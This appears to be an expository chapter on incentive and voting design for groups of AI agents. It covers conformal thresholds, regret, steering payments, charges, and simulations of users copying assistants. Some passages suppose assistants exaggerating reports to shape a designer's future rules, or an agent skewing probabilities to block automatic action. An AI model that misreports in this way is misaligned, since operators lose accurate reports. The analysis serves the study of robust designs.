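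Wang and colleagues' remedy is to let the system act only when the group's answer is clear enough, and to set that bar by a method with a provable error rate, called conformal prediction. It works like this:

1. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages them.
2. The operator runs the group on questions with known answers and records the average probability that it gave to each correct one.
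3. Suppose there are 99 such questions and the operator accepts a 5% error rate. The threshold is then the fifth-lowest of the recorded probabilities.
4. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

The kept answers include the correct one at least 95% of the time if the new question is of the same kind as the 99 test questions. When the correct answers to all 100 questions are ranked by probability, the new question's answer is equally likely to hold any place, and the system discards it only if it ranks in the lowest five. The agents don't have to be accurate, independent or honest about their confidence, as long as they behave as they did on the test questions.

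In the experiments, the kept answers included the correct one 93.0 to 97.6% of the time. After the last round, the method flagged 82% of the cases in which the group had agreed on a wrong answer and 32% of those in which it had agreed on the right one. Results varied greatly by subject. In law, the system typically kept about seven of the ten answers. If it stopped as soon as one answer remained, it would have acted alone on only 6% of law questions, compared with 98% in mathematics, where it caught only 11% of the wrong agreements.

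A simpler rule, which acts only if the top answer has a probability of at least 95%, caught almost as many wrong agreements (79%) and raised fewer false alarms (27%). The conformal method's advantage is its guarantee, but that guarantee is limited. It holds on average across questions, not for each subject or answer. It also assumes that the operator chooses the stopping round in advance. Finally, it applies to the whole set of kept answers, so when only one remains, that answer can be wrong more than 5% of the time.

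### When agents learn how their votes are used

| Guarantee | What it assumes | If agents learn how their votes are used |
|---|---|---|
| No method of ranking meets Arrow's five conditions | Three or more options, rankings only | Still true, since it doesn't depend on behaviour |
| Any rule without a dictator is open to lying (Gibbard–Satterthwaite) | Three or more possible winners, any rankings, no chance | Still true, and agents may get better at finding the lies that pay |
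| Honesty is a dominant strategy under the median rule | Options on a line, single-peaked preferences, a fixed set of voters | Holds, but owners may learn to add copies |
| A large majority is almost surely right (Condorcet) | Two answers, better than even accuracy, independent errors, sincere votes | Fails if agents start copying one another or want a particular answer to win |
| The kept answers include the right one (conformal prediction) | New questions and agents' behaviour match the test | Fails until the operator tests again |

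An agent may need to learn very little to influence the outcome under the conformal method. On engineering questions after the last round, Wang and colleagues' system kept every answer with an average probability of at least 0.5%. If one of three agents gives an answer 2%, that alone raises the answer's average above the threshold, and the system has to ask a person whenever it keeps more than one answer. An agent that prefers human review can therefore block automatic action almost whenever it wants. Forcing automatic action is harder because the agent doesn't directly control the probabilities that the other two report, though it may persuade them in the debate.

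Designers can also train a neural network on past votes to act as the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that voters can still sometimes gain by lying about their preferences if the rule is deterministic, lets three or more options win and doesn't always follow one voter's choice. Training the network against simulated voters who lie may reduce how often this works. But a network that reliably picks the same winners as a familiar rule can still violate that rule's principles on unfamiliar ballots, so designers have to test for those principles separately.

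Agents can also exploit a rule that is adjusted based on their past reports. An and Du describe research on repeated auctions in which the seller adjusts the mechanism to past bids, and bidders profit by shaping what the seller learns. Even the median can lose its protection against exaggeration this way. If an operator placed next month's fixed ballots according to this month's reports, an assistant that benefits from a higher limit would have an incentive to exaggerate now.

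## Paying agents that learn as they play

An agent in a second-price auction needs no experience, because bidding its true value is the best strategy from the first round. Most games have no such strategy, and many agents learn what works by trial and error. These agents may be far from an equilibrium when a designer starts paying them, and each payment affects what they learn next. A designer can still get guarantees by assuming only that agents eventually stop repeating a mistake that lowers their payoff.

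### Regret

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every round. After *T* rounds, it is

*Rᵢ*(*T*) = max over *a* of Σₜ [*uᵢ*(*a*, *a*₋ᵢᵗ) − *uᵢ*(*aᵗ*)]

where *aᵗ* lists all agents' actions in round *t* and *a*₋ᵢᵗ lists those of everyone except agent *i*. Suppose an assistant has chosen between two servers ten times and finished 5 jobs. If it would have finished 7 by always using server A and 4 by always using server B, its regret is 2, or 0.2 per round.

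A no-regret learner's average regret, *Rᵢ*(*T*)/*T*, falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other agents do. Multiplicative weights is one simple way to achieve this. The agent starts with the same weight on every action and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with what that action earned or would have earned. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are *m* actions, the agent's total regret is at most √(*T* ln *m*). With two actions, its average regret is at most about 0.08 per round after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 10,000.

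The formula holds the others' moves fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, an agent's average regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated. A no-regret learner therefore has to cooperate less and less often, even with a partner that would have rewarded cooperation. Repeated play can sustain cooperation between far-sighted agents, but not between no-regret learners.

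If every agent in a group is a no-regret learner, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, agents' choices may be correlated, but no agent would gain by switching to a single fixed action. A game can have many such equilibria, and some may be very bad for the group.

### How much welfare can be lost

The price of anarchy is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten servers, and agents on the same server share its value equally. One server is worth 10 and the other nine are worth 1 each. If all ten choose the server worth 10, each gets 1 and none would gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Its total payoff is 10, while one agent on each server would produce 19, so the price of anarchy is at least 1.9.

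To show that it can't be much higher, we can use a condition called smoothness, which the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden developed. Write *W*(*a*) for the total payoff of outcome *a*. A game is smooth with constants *λ* and *μ* if, for any two outcomes *a* and *a\**,

Σᵢ *uᵢ*(*aᵢ\**, *a*₋ᵢ) ≥ *λW*(*a\**) − *μW*(*a*)

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would earn if it alone switched from its part in *a* to its part in *a\**. In the server game, both constants are 1. An agent that switches to an empty server gets that server's full value, and the servers used in *a\** but empty in *a* are together worth at least *W*(*a\**) − *W*(*a*).

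Now let *a* be an equilibrium and *a\** the best outcome:

1. No agent gains by switching alone, so *W*(*a*) ≥ Σᵢ *uᵢ*(*aᵢ\**, *a*₋ᵢ).
2. Smoothness then gives *W*(*a*) ≥ *λW*(*a\**) − *μW*(*a*).
3. Rearranging gives *W*(*a*) ≥ *W*(*a\**) · *λ*/(1 + *μ*).

Every equilibrium of the server game therefore achieves at least half the best total.

The argument uses the equilibrium only in step 1, and only for one fixed switch per agent. No-regret learners satisfy that step on average, apart from their regret. Their average total is therefore at least

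[*λW*(*a\**) − Σᵢ *Rᵢ*(*T*)/*T*]/(1 + *μ*)

If each of the ten agents has an average regret of 0.1, the group's total averages at least (19 − 1)/2 = 9, even if the agents' behaviour never settles. For comparison, the total would be 1 if all ten crowded onto one small server.

Such a bound can't guarantee a better outcome than the worst equilibrium. In the one-round public goods game with *k* = 2, every agent keeps its endowment in the worst equilibrium, which produces half the best possible total payoff but has a welfare efficiency of 0. To raise the total, a designer has to change these agents' payoffs.

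### A promise that mostly goes unpaid

In a stag hunt, agents can do well without lasting payments, but they may need a temporary incentive to get there. Suppose two agents each earn 4 if both hunt stag, while taking hare always earns 3 and hunting stag alone earns nothing. There are two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both take hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner does so more than three quarters of the time, so two learners that start by choosing at random will drift towards hare.

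Suppose the designer promises to pay a stag hunter 3 + *a* if the other agent takes hare and *a* otherwise, where *a* is a small bonus.

| An agent's payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Stag, without the promise | 4 | 0 |
| Stag, with the promise | 4 + *a* | 3 + *a* |

Hunting stag is now a dominant strategy. Once both agents hunt stag, the designer pays each only *a*, because neither needs compensation for a missing partner.

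Monderer and Tennenholtz call an outcome *k*-implementable if such promises can bring it about while paying at most *k*. Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, so it is 0-implementable and *a* could be zero. But without the bonus, an agent whose partner takes hare earns 3 whether it hunts stag or hare, and a learner needs a strict advantage to learn to switch.

The size of the bonus involves a trade-off. Suppose each agent's average regret is at most *r*. An agent loses at least *a* each time it takes hare, so it can do this in at most a share *r*/*a* of the rounds. The designer pays an agent at most *a* per round, plus 3 whenever its partner takes hare, which averages no more than *a* + 3*r*/*a*. With *r* = 0.01, the limits are:

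| Bonus *a* | Rounds in which an agent takes hare | Average payment per agent and round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.65 |
| 0.17 | 6% | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 2% | 0.56 |

With a tiny bonus, agents can keep taking hare for longer and the designer has to compensate their partners, but a large bonus is itself expensive. If regret falls by a factor of 100, the designer can cut the bonus by a factor of 10, and both limits fall by a factor of 10.

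This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma. When both agents cooperate, either could gain 1 by defecting, so a designer that can't impose fines has to pay each of them more than 1 in every round for as long as it wants cooperation.

### What the steering theorems guarantee

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, prove that similar payments work in any normal-form game, where all agents choose once, at the same time. The designer knows the game and a bound on the agents' regret, and picks as its target a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomizes. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it pays each agent that plays its part a small bonus, plus 1 if any other agent does not. As the number of rounds grows, the average payment and the distance between actual play and the target both approach zero.

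This can take a very long time. If regret grows with the square root of *T*, the bounds on both quantities shrink with the fourth root of *T*, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For two agents that choose between two actions using multiplicative weights, the bound on the average payment is still 0.16 after a million rounds. The constants in these bounds aren't optimised, so actual payments may be much lower.

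Although the average payment vanishes, no fixed total budget is enough. Suppose a designer with a budget of 100 wants two agents to leave an old convention for a better one. The agents play the old convention whenever the payments leave it an equilibrium. In any other round, they choose a combination of actions that earns them more than 0.5 in payments. The money runs out after at most 200 such rounds, and the agents stay with the old convention from then on. These rounds add only a limited amount of regret, so the agents still count as no-regret learners. Monderer and Tennenholtz could promise a cost of zero because they assumed that agents play a dominant strategy as soon as they have one.

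Steering is harder when agents move in sequence and the designer sees only the moves they make. Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct a stag hunt with *n* agents and *n* + 1 equally likely situations. In *n* of these, a different agent decides alone, earning 0.5 for hare and nothing for stag. In the other, all the agents hunt together and choose in turn, starting with a random agent. Everyone gets 1 if all of them choose stag, but the joint hunt ends with nothing for anyone as soon as one agent chooses hare. An agent can't tell whether it is deciding alone or taking part in the joint hunt.

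Suppose all the agents take hare, and the designer wants to reward one of them for switching to stag without also having to pay when everyone hunts stag. It can do so only if it sees another agent take hare afterwards. That happens only when the switching agent moves first in a joint hunt. It does this 1/*n* as often as it plays the solo rounds in which it gives up 0.5, so the reward has to exceed *n*/2. With 20 agents, this is more than ten times the largest payoff in the game.

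No fixed limit on the payment per round is therefore high enough for every game of this kind. Steering is possible again if the limit can rise with the number of rounds, *T*. However, the bounds shrink only with the eighth root of *T*, so making them ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds.

### When the designer doesn't know the payoffs

An API operator doesn't know what a served request is worth to a stranger's assistant. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a designer can learn such values by paying no-regret learners and observing their actions.

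Suppose an agent earns 0.7 from one action and 0.3 from another, and the designer knows neither number. The designer starts by paying 1 for each action. After every round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent just used and raises the other by the same amount. The agent initially favours the better action, so the payment for that action falls until the agent has no reason to prefer either. The payments average about 0.8 for the first action and 1.2 for the second, and the difference of 0.4 is how much more the first action is worth to the agent. The designer can learn only such differences, because an agent that earned 1 more from both actions would behave in the same way.

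A learner's response to a payment also depends on its past, so trying a few payments to see when the agent switches may be unreliable. An agent that has so far done better than any fixed action would have can ignore a new payment for many rounds and still have no regret.

With several agents, the designer studies one at a time. It tells each of the others which action to take, pays them 2 for obeying, and repeats the procedure for every combination of the others' actions. This assumes the agents have no regret for each instruction taken separately, so what they learned earlier doesn't interfere.

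The number of action combinations limits the method to small groups. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have over a billion. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to the number of combinations, and that the total payment grows with the number of rounds. An operator with hundreds of assistants would need a game with more structure, or a way to steer without learning everyone's payoffs, which they leave as an open problem.

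### What a designer can achieve at best

After learning the payoffs, a designer still has to choose a target. In the stag hunt, it can have the target almost for free, while in the prisoner's dilemma the target may not be worth the price. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the options with a correlated equilibrium with payments. The designer draws a combination of actions from some distribution, privately recommends to each agent its own part, and promises payments that can depend on everyone's recommendations and actions. It is an equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. The designer's value is

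*F* = E[*U*₀(*a*) − Σᵢ *Pᵢ*(*a*, *a*)]

where E is the average over recommendations *a*, *U*₀(*a*) is what the designer gains if the agents follow them, and *Pᵢ*(*a*, *a*) is what it then pays agent *i*.

Suppose an operator saves 3 each round that two assistants in a prisoner's dilemma both cooperate. The smallest payments that make them cooperate are 1 each, so the operator keeps 1. If it saved only 1.5, it would do best to pay nothing and let them defect. In the stag hunt, it would keep the whole saving.

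The highest value of *F* in any such equilibrium is also the most a designer can count on, because against some no-regret algorithms even a designer that knows the game exactly can't do better in the long run. A designer that starts out knowing nothing about the payoffs can get as close to this value as it likes, given enough rounds. But some learning algorithms are easier to exploit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite work from 2019 showing that, in games without payments, a player facing a learner that follows past average payoffs can sometimes earn more than it could against an agent that always responds optimally.

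Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that payments alone can't steer learners to some equilibria in which agents randomise, so those targets require the recommendations too. With private recommendations, the payments from the stag hunt work as before, except that they now reward each agent for following its recommendation.

### Adjusting charges while agents adapt

An operator with many users can adjust a charge gradually instead of learning each agent's payoffs. Suppose many assistants choose between two servers. The delay on server A, in seconds, equals the share of assistants that use it, while server B always takes one second. Server A is never slower than B, so everyone uses it, and the average delay is one second. If only half used it, the average would be 0.75 seconds.

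Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose charging agents for their externality, the difference between what an action costs everyone and what it costs the agent itself. On server A, the externality is *x*, because another user adds that much to the delay of the others. The operator moves the charge *p* a small step *β* towards the externality it currently observes:

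*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βx*

If the assistants adapt quickly, they spread out until server A's delay plus its charge equals one second, so *x* = 1 − *p*. With *β* = 0.1, the charge rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and eventually settles at 0.5, with half the assistants on each server. With *β* = 1, the charge would alternate forever between 0, when all the assistants use server A, and 1, when none do.

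A charge that has stopped changing equals the externality, which makes the resulting equilibrium socially optimal. The operator doesn't need to know how the agents learn, but it does need to know how their actions affect costs. Several conditions have to hold for the charge to settle:

- For any charge, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which doesn't jump when the charge changes slightly.
- The total cost is a smooth and strictly convex function of the agents' behaviour, so it has only one minimum.
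- The agents' learning reaches the equilibrium if the charge stays constant, and the charge changes much more slowly than they learn.
- The charge would settle if the agents were always in equilibrium.

The stag hunt violates the first condition because it has two equilibria without payments. Maheshwari and colleagues verify convergence for two types of game. In road networks, they prove convergence only for tolls that start close enough to the optimum.

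Many other methods change the charge in whichever direction lowers the total cost, and they can get stuck. If server A's charge starts at 1.5, nobody uses it, and a slightly lower charge wouldn't change that, so these methods leave the charge at 1.5. Under the externality rule, the charge falls because a server without users has an externality of zero.

A designer may also have to learn what the agents want while it steers them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study this for agents whose actions change a shared state over time, such as countries that pollute a common environment. Each season, a planner sets taxes and subsidies that would be optimal if its current estimates of the agents' preferences were correct. It adds small random changes to keep the agents' responses informative, and uses those responses to improve its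 estimates. The random changes shrink each season so that they do less harm.

The average extra cost compared with a fully informed planner approaches zero, and so does the average net budget, since taxes pay for the subsidies. The speed of convergence depends on how many numbers describe the shared state. With the best schedule of random changes, halving the bound on the extra cost takes about 8 times as many seasons if one number describes the state, and about 2,000 times as many if five do. The proof also assumes linear dynamics that the planner knows, quadratic costs, and a unique equilibrium that the agents play exactly in every season. Only the planner learns in this model, so the result doesn't cover agents that are still learning.

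### Searching for the best payments

Designers can also treat the problem as a two-level optimisation. The lower level computes how agents respond to a set of payments, and the upper level searches for the payments with the best result. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) develops such a method for agents that each solve their own planning problem and don't affect one another. The method needs bounded rewards, smooth costs and small enough steps. Even then, the paper proves only that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the payments bring no improvement.

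Their own example shows how little that may be worth. Two agents each have a favourite destination. The leader gains 5 if one of them goes to the other's destination, and 6 if both do. The first agent will switch for a payment of 1 and the second for a payment of 2.

| Payments offered | Leader's gain | Left after payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to the first agent | 5 | 4 |
| 2 to the second agent | 5 | 3 |
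| Both | 6 | 3 |

All four rows are stationary points. If a leader that pays nothing tries paying a little, it loses money and neither agent changes its behaviour. In a test with two simulated robots, Wei and colleagues ran their algorithm from the same starting payments but with three different initial guesses about the robots' behaviour. The leader ended up with 8.9, 1.7 and 0.07. The method also assumes that an agent with two equally good options picks the one the leader prefers, so a cautious designer should offer slightly more than the calculated payment.

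*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) replaces the separate search for each game with a neural network that learns a general policy for setting incentives. The network receives a description of a game and changes the game's payoffs. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium of the changed game. The system then calculates how each change to the first network would affect the result at that equilibrium, and adjusts the network accordingly. A single network handles games with 2 to 16 actions per player.

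This requires an equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs. Nash equilibria don't, because a game can have several separate ones that appear or vanish as payoffs change. Thoma and colleagues therefore use approximate correlated equilibria, which form a connected set, and always select the most random one. Real learners may not reach the selected equilibrium. In a stag hunt, no-regret learners can settle on hunting hare every time, and a policy optimised for a different equilibrium may not prevent this. Training doesn't guarantee the best policy either, although Thoma and colleagues expect training on many games at once to help the network avoid some poor solutions.

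### Do language models learn like this?

A bonus affects behaviour only if the agent responds to what its actions earn. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether five language models respond this way. Six agents started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contributed less than 120 in total, they lost all their remaining units with a known probability. On average, the group earns most by contributing nothing when this risk is below 50%, and 20 units each when it is above.

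In groups of identical agents, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per agent at every positive risk level. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more. Four models also contributed when there was no risk at all, although this gained nothing for anyone. The original prompt spoke of a climate account and never told the agents what to aim for. Replacing such wording with neutral terms made little difference at zero risk. Adding that only the agent's own final payoff mattered made a large difference for most models, as these average contributions show:

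| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the full share at high risk. An agent that strongly dislikes risk might contribute 20 even at a risk of 10%, so Claude's and Gemini's flat contributions aren't necessarily a mistake. But when Huynh and colleagues asked which strategy paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly. They changed their answers with the risk while still contributing about the same. A designer therefore can't rely on agents' answers about which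 action pays more to predict whether they will respond to a bonus.

A test with scripted partners lets us calculate regret directly. If five partners always contribute 4 units, the group reaches its target without the sixth agent, so every unit that agent contributes is wasted and its regret equals its total contribution. Average regret was 4.5 units for GPT, 10.9 for Gemini, 15.3 for Claude, 20.4 for Qwen and 32.9 for Grok. Multiplicative weights would guarantee a regret of no more than about 13 over ten rounds with three actions. GPT and Gemini stayed within that limit, and Claude came close. Half of Grok's contributions came after the target had been met. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic.

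Four of the models responded much more to their partners than to risk. In games with partners that always contributed the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in these models' contributions. Risk, including how its effect varied with the partners, explained at most 5%. For an agent that always chose its best response, risk alone would have explained half of the variation.

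The clearest example is Qwen's last round. With five partners that contributed 2 units every round, Qwen typically contributed 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, which left the group 2 units short. At a risk of 90%, contributing those last 2 units would have guaranteed it 20 units. Withholding them gave it a 10% chance of keeping 22, worth 2.2 on average. An agent that ignores a difference of nearly 18 units may well ignore a small bonus too. The same habit can make a group of other agents miss the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games.

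Payments could still steer language models. Huynh and colleagues didn't offer any, each game lasted only ten rounds, and the agents had no earlier games to learn from. The study also used inexpensive models, the kind companies might deploy in large numbers, and more capable ones may respond differently. In *CoopEval*, contracts, which also change what agents earn, raised cooperation.

The steering theorems require the designer to know a bound on the agents' regret. For language models, the designer would have to estimate this bound in a pilot that offers real bonuses, states the agents' goal in the prompt as users would, and runs long enough to show whether average regret keeps falling.

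## When users copy whatever earns most

Even if agents never learn, a good mix may not last, because users replace assistants that earn little with ones that earn more.

### Why contributors disappear

The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Suppose a share *x* of a very large population always contributes in the one-round public goods game, and the rest always keep. Agents meet in random groups of *n*.

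As before, contributing earns 1 − *k/n* less than keeping, whatever the others do. Keepers make up 1 − *x* of the population, so contributors earn (1 − *x*)(1 − *k/n*) less than the population average. Multiplying this by the contributors' share gives the rate of change:

*dx/dt* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *k/n*)

In a social dilemma *k* is smaller than *n*, so the share of contributors falls whenever both types are present. The ratio of contributors to keepers shrinks exponentially at the rate 1 − *k/n*. With *k* = 2, contributors fall from 90% to 10% of the population in 8.8 units of time when groups have four members, and in 4.5 units when groups have 64. The length of a unit depends on how often users reconsider their choice.

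A fine *F* on keeping changes the equation to *dx/dt* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*F* − 1 + *k/n*). Contributors spread if the fine exceeds 1 − *k/n*, the same threshold above which contributing is a dominant strategy. A fine barely above this threshold works slowly. In groups of four, a fine of 0.6 takes 44 units of time to raise contributors from 10% to 90%, while a fine of 1 takes 8.8.

Punishment had a similar effect on simulated societies of language models in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025). When the prompt gave no numbers for punishment, defectors took over by the second iteration. When each punishment reduced the target's payoff by 3 and the punisher's by 1, defectors declined. When it reduced the target's payoff by 6, a cooperative strategy quickly took over the whole population.

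### 512 users who copy one another

Willis and colleagues simulated copying among 512 users, using the strategies that language models had written for them. Each user has a model (Claude, Gemini or GPT) and an attitude (Collective or Selfish). A generation has four steps:

1. Every user's assistant plays at least four games in random groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, of 64.
2. Each user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βg*)). Here *g* is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* is the strength of selection, which the researchers set to 1.
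3. Each user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. Users whose set-up has changed get a new strategy of the matching kind, since they can't see the code that a peer's assistant runs.

Copying is quite haphazard in this model. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one who earned 0.1 more only 52.5% of the time. But small differences can add up over 2,000 generations. Willis and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times and averaged the last 100 generations:

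| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If earnings did not influence copying, half of the users would be Collective on average. In groups of 64, fewer than a fifth are, and welfare is poor in all three games. Welfare in the collective risk dilemma is 23%, slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. The total in that game is lowest when a group falls one contributor short of averting the disaster.

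In large groups, GPT with a Selfish attitude was the most common set-up in two of the games, used by 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk dilemma. Groups made up mostly of these agents had done very badly in the earlier tests with fixed mixes. Users adopt this set-up because it earns more than the alternatives in a mixed population, but its advantage shrinks as the agents it exploits disappear.

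Welfare in the public goods game also depends on how closely users follow earnings. When Willis and colleagues lowered *β* to 0.25, welfare efficiency rose to 71% in groups of 4 and 19% in groups of 64. When they raised *β* to 4, efficiency fell to 49% and 1%. A public ranking of assistants by earnings might therefore make a social dilemma worse.

Real users may also stay with an assistant because they are loyal to the brand, find switching a nuisance, or care about something other than earnings. The simulation leaves out these factors, and Willis and colleagues present it as an indication of risks rather than a forecast.

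### How small groups can protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection is the likely reason more users stay Collective in small groups. Cooperators earn less than selfish agents within a mixed group, but they can still spread if groups full of cooperators do much better than other groups. The share of Collective users varies more by chance in small groups. If 35% of all users are Collective, at least half the members are Collective in 44% of random groups of 4, but in only about 1% of random groups of 64.

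This variation isn't enough by itself. The replicator equation already averages over all random groups, and it predicts that unconditional contributors decline in groups of four too. Cooperators also need to stop contributing when in a bad group.

Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, and some agents contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else did, while the rest always keep. In a group of four conditional agents, each earns 40. A keeper that replaces one of them earns 21.5, because the others stop contributing after one round. If the group already contains a keeper, a conditional agent earns only 0.5 less than it would by always keeping. Conditional agents therefore earn more than keepers on average once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, they must make up about 95%, because a single keeper ends cooperation and larger groups are more likely to contain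 one.

An operator might get better results by dividing a shared resource into small pools, each with its own users and capacity. The pools would have to be separate enough that heavy use in one doesn't slow down the others.

The simulations only partly support this explanation. In the public goods game, the Collective share was much higher in groups of four than in groups of 64, as expected. That share also barely changed when each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of 4, so it doesn't depend on a few users getting lucky groups. In the common pool game, however, welfare was high mainly because of which model users chose. Gemini had 84% of the users, almost half of them Selfish, and its strategies harvest with restraint in small groups under either attitude. When Willis and colleagues raised *β* to 4, only 12% of users were still Collective, but welfare efficiency rose to 94%.

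### When copying favours cooperators

Tewolde and colleagues found that selection can also increase cooperation. They started with a population in which six models were equally common, used the payoffs from their match-ups to calculate what each model would earn, and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The table shows average payoffs over four games, scaled from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates:

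| Device | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a device, the whole population ended up defecting in three of the games, and the remaining 0.021 came entirely from the trust game. This agrees with the results of Willis and colleagues, because in both studies users move to whichever agents earn most. Without a device, GPT-4o cooperated more than the other models, earned less and died out. With a mediator, GPT-4o and Qwen earned less because they often failed to delegate. As their shares shrank, the remaining agents could rely on one another to delegate.

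In a prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round, selection can spread either cooperation or defection, depending on the starting population. Two conditional cooperators, which cooperate until somebody defects, earn 10 each. If one of them meets an agent that always defects, it earns 4 and the defector earns 7. Two defectors earn 5 each. Conditional cooperators earn more on average if they make up over a quarter of the population, so selection favours them. If they start below a quarter, selection eliminates them.

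Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since Willis and colleagues' games also last 20 rounds. But the agents in those games know which round is the last and see only how many others cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues' agents don't know when the game will end, can see what each partner did, and play in groups of two or three. In their three-player public goods game, selection under repetition raised the scaled payoff from 0.33 to 0.99. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test whether this also happens in groups of 64.

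Selection can also change how models rank. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was the second-best earner in the equal mix but finished second-worst after selection. Benchmark rankings based on an equal mix of models may therefore be a poor guide to which agents users will eventually adopt.

### What six fixed models can't show

These simulations select only among the six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Real users can also write new instructions, and developers can build agents that exploit the current population's behavior.

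Repetition is especially vulnerable to this. In a population of conditional cooperators, an agent that cooperates unconditionally also earns 10, so such agents can become more common by chance. An agent that always defects earns 15 against an unconditional cooperator and 7 against a conditional one. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 37.5% of the population, a new defector earns more than 10 on average, and defection starts to spread. The simulations can't show this sequence because they include neither chance nor new strategies.

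Contracts are less vulnerable to exploitation, because a well-designed contract makes cooperating an agent's best choice whatever the others do. To gain, an exploiter would have to propose a contract that favours itself, and the other agents can refuse to sign it.

Results differ between models when agents can write new strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes with a donor game, in which agents can give up resources to benefit others. In each of ten generations, the top-earning half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote strategies with advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that these trends came from a bias in how the models rewrite strategies rather than from selection. A control group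 in which earnings don't affect survival would help separate the two explanations.

Another limitation is that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every device, so a population that starts with very few cooperators might stay that way.

There is no evolutionary result for reputation, because the simulation requires a payoff for each pair of models, and under reputation the outcome between two models depends on how both acted with other partners. Reputation was also the weakest device in the equal mix, so a designer can't assume that selection would improve it as much as it improved the others.

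### Keeping some agents fixed

A designer can also run its own agents that never switch strategy, while users continue to copy one another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small share of unconditional cooperators stabilises cooperation, and notes that the benefits of these cooperators depend on the strength of selection.

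The one-round public goods game shows why. Fixed contributors don't change the difference in earnings, so they can only help by being there for users to copy. Under the copying rule that Willis and colleagues use, but with unscaled payoffs, all users eventually contribute if the fixed agents' share of a large population is at least

1 − *e*^(−*β*(1 − *k/n*))

In groups of four with *k* = 2, this share is 5% at *β* = 0.1, 39% at *β* = 1 and 99% at *β* = 10. A smaller share has a partial effect, so with 20% fixed contributors and *β* = 1, about 39% of the users contribute. Raising all payoffs tenfold has the same effect as raising *β* tenfold. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that, under this copying rule, higher stakes help unconditional defectors to invade. Fixed contributors are therefore least effective when users have the most to gain from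 switching.

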